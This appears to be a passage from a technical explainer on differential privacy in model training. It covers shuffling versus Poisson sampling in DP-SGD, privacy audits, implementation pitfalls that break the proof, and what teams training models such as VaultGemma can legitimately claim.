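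| Noise multiplier | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

Shuffling fails to hide a record because the other records can reveal which batch it is in. Suppose batches contain 100 records and every other record's gradient is −1. A batch without the record in question sums to −100, while the batch that contains it sums to −99 plus that record's gradient. Noise obscures this difference, but if there is little noise, an observer can often tell which batch contains the record. With Poisson sampling, each record joins a batch independently, so the other records don't reveal where it is.

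Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling requires a smaller δ than Poisson sampling when ε is large enough. They also prove that shuffling is always at least as private as visiting the records in a fixed order, so developers who shuffle can safely quote the fixed-order bound. For E passes and a noise multiplier σ, that bound is μ = √E/σ, with neighbours defined by blanking out one record. One pass at σ = 0.5 gives μ = 2, or ε ≈ 11 at δ = 10⁻⁶, so in the first row of the table shuffling added almost no privacy over a fixed order. To reach μ = 0.5 under this bound, a developer needs σ = 2 for one pass and σ = 4 for four.

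The alternative is to use true Poisson sampling. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable DP-SGD* that the gap also exists for training with several passes, and developed a way to run Poisson sampling on very large datasets. VaultGemma uses a version of this method, which draws a random batch, then pads it with blanks or trims it to a fixed size. The chips process 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences per step, about 6,300 more than the average draw. That margin is nearly nine standard deviations, so the code will almost never trim a batch, and padding takes up less than 2% of the batch.

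### What audits measure

An audit turns an attack's error rates into a lower bound on ε. If the false-alarm rate is at most 1% and the attack misses at most half of the cases, the inequalities above imply that ε is at least ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9.

Annamalai and colleagues use cautious upper limits on both error rates, so that luck does not inflate the result. Establishing a high value therefore takes many runs. Even if an attack never errs in 1,000 runs with the record and 1,000 without it, 95% confidence limits support only ε ≥ 5.6. Training a model like VaultGemma thousands of times for such a test is impractical, so most audits of this kind use small networks.

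An audit of shuffled training measured up to four times the ε that Poisson sampling would give, in settings taken from leading private models. For a small convolutional network trained on images of clothing with a claimed ε of 1, the audit measured an ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, it measured 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. The largest gaps appeared with small batches and attackers who could insert gradients they had designed.

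Some code shuffles even less thoroughly, either shuffling only part of the data at a time or forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. Annamalai and colleagues found one or the other in 2.6% of public code repositories for ordinary, non-private training. At a claimed ε of 0.1, the measured leakage corresponded to an ε of at least 0.29 for partial shuffling and at least 1.00 for batch shuffling.

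For correctly sampled DP-SGD, measured leakage comes close to the proved bound if the attacker sees every step and can insert worst-case gradients, but it usually falls well short when the target is an ordinary record. If an audit measures more leakage than the claimed ε allows, the claim is wrong, and audits have exposed programming errors this way. But low measured leakage does not establish a guarantee, as Modi and co-authors showed with the filter they built.

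### Other places where the proof can fail

Shuffling is one of several practices that invalidate the privacy proof regardless of the shape of the loss.

Batch normalisation makes each record's gradient depend on the rest of the batch. In a batch of 100 with C = 1, removing one record could therefore change the sum of clipped gradients by up to 199, although the noise is scaled for a change of 1. The layer also stores running averages of the data, which the developer publishes without noise as part of the model. VaultGemma instead uses RMSNorm, a layer that normalises the values in a sequence without using any other sequence.

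Steps before training can also leak information about the data. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) lists tokenizers among the components that can prevent a rigorous guarantee. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and its vocabulary depends on which strings are common in the text it was built from. VaultGemma shares a non-private tokenizer with other Google models. One document is unlikely to change a vocabulary of 256,000 entries, but the stated ε covers only training, not the tokenizer.

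Using private data to choose settings also leaks information, as with the penalty in output perturbation. If a developer trains ten models and publishes the one with the best score on private validation records, a single validation record can decide which model wins. Unless the developer adds noise to that choice, those records have no guarantee. Using public validation data avoids the problem, and private selection methods solve it but increase ε. The VaultGemma team modelled the best learning rate from seven trial runs per configuration, and the ε of 2 covers only the final run.

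The clipping threshold C needs similar care. If the code sets C to the exact median of the current gradient norms, the noise, which has standard deviation σC, depends on the data. An observer who knows the other records' gradients can subtract them and estimate the standard deviation from the remaining noise. With a million parameters, the estimate is accurate to about 0.07%, so the observer could detect a record that shifts the median by 1% after a single step. A threshold fixed in advance avoids this leak, and a noisy estimate of the median is safe if the developer includes its privacy loss in the total.

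Finally, computers cannot produce continuous noise. If a program's noise is always a multiple of 0.001, and the true sum is 0.0004 on one dataset and 0.0007 on its neighbour, the fourth decimal of the output reveals which dataset was used, however large the noise. Real floating-point numbers are more complicated, but they create the same danger as the hinge loss does in objective perturbation, because some outputs are possible on one dataset and impossible on the other. Rounding the sum to the same grid as the noise, and drawing the noise from a distribution designed for that grid, removes the problem.

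Near and colleagues compare this kind of programming to cryptography and strongly recommend well-tested libraries over custom code. One option is JAX Privacy, the open-source library that Google used for VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents the library as a tool for companies that want to fine-tune language models on their own data.

### What a team with a robust loss can claim

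A team that trains a ReLU network on the absolute or quantile loss with correctly implemented DP-SGD can report the same ε and δ as it would for a smooth loss with the same settings. It should also state the protected unit, the definition of neighbouring datasets and the sampling method. Near and colleagues advise publishing the original parameters of the privacy analysis as well, because ε alone can mislead. In one of their examples, the same guarantee can be stated as ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² or ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰.

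The draft guidelines say that an ε of up to 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values up to 20, and the draft warns that the larger ones do not always provide meaningful privacy. By that standard VaultGemma's ε of 2 is moderate, but its guarantee covers a single sequence, which is a weaker unit than the recommended default. According to NIST, the changes in the final version of March 2025 made the wording more precise.

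Some robust methods need extra care because they combine information across records. Statistical software often sets the Huber threshold to a multiple of the median absolute residual. In DP-SGD, one record could then change the threshold and therefore every other record's gradient, as with batch normalisation. To prevent this, the team can fix the threshold in advance or estimate it privately, as Chang and co-authors did. Methods that discard the largest tenth of the losses in each batch are easier to repair. Adding one record can push another out of the gradient sum, so the sum can change by up to 2C instead of C. Doubling the noise restores the guarantee.

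If the team fine-tunes an existing model privately, the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records, as with frozen layers. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because noise added during fine-tuning does not erase personal details that the original model has memorised. The guarantee also does not cover the stored data, so it offers no protection if a breach exposes the raw records.

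A team that trains with a robust loss, clipping, or both, but adds no noise, cannot claim a differential-privacy guarantee for any ε, no matter how well its training resists outliers or how little leakage an audit finds.
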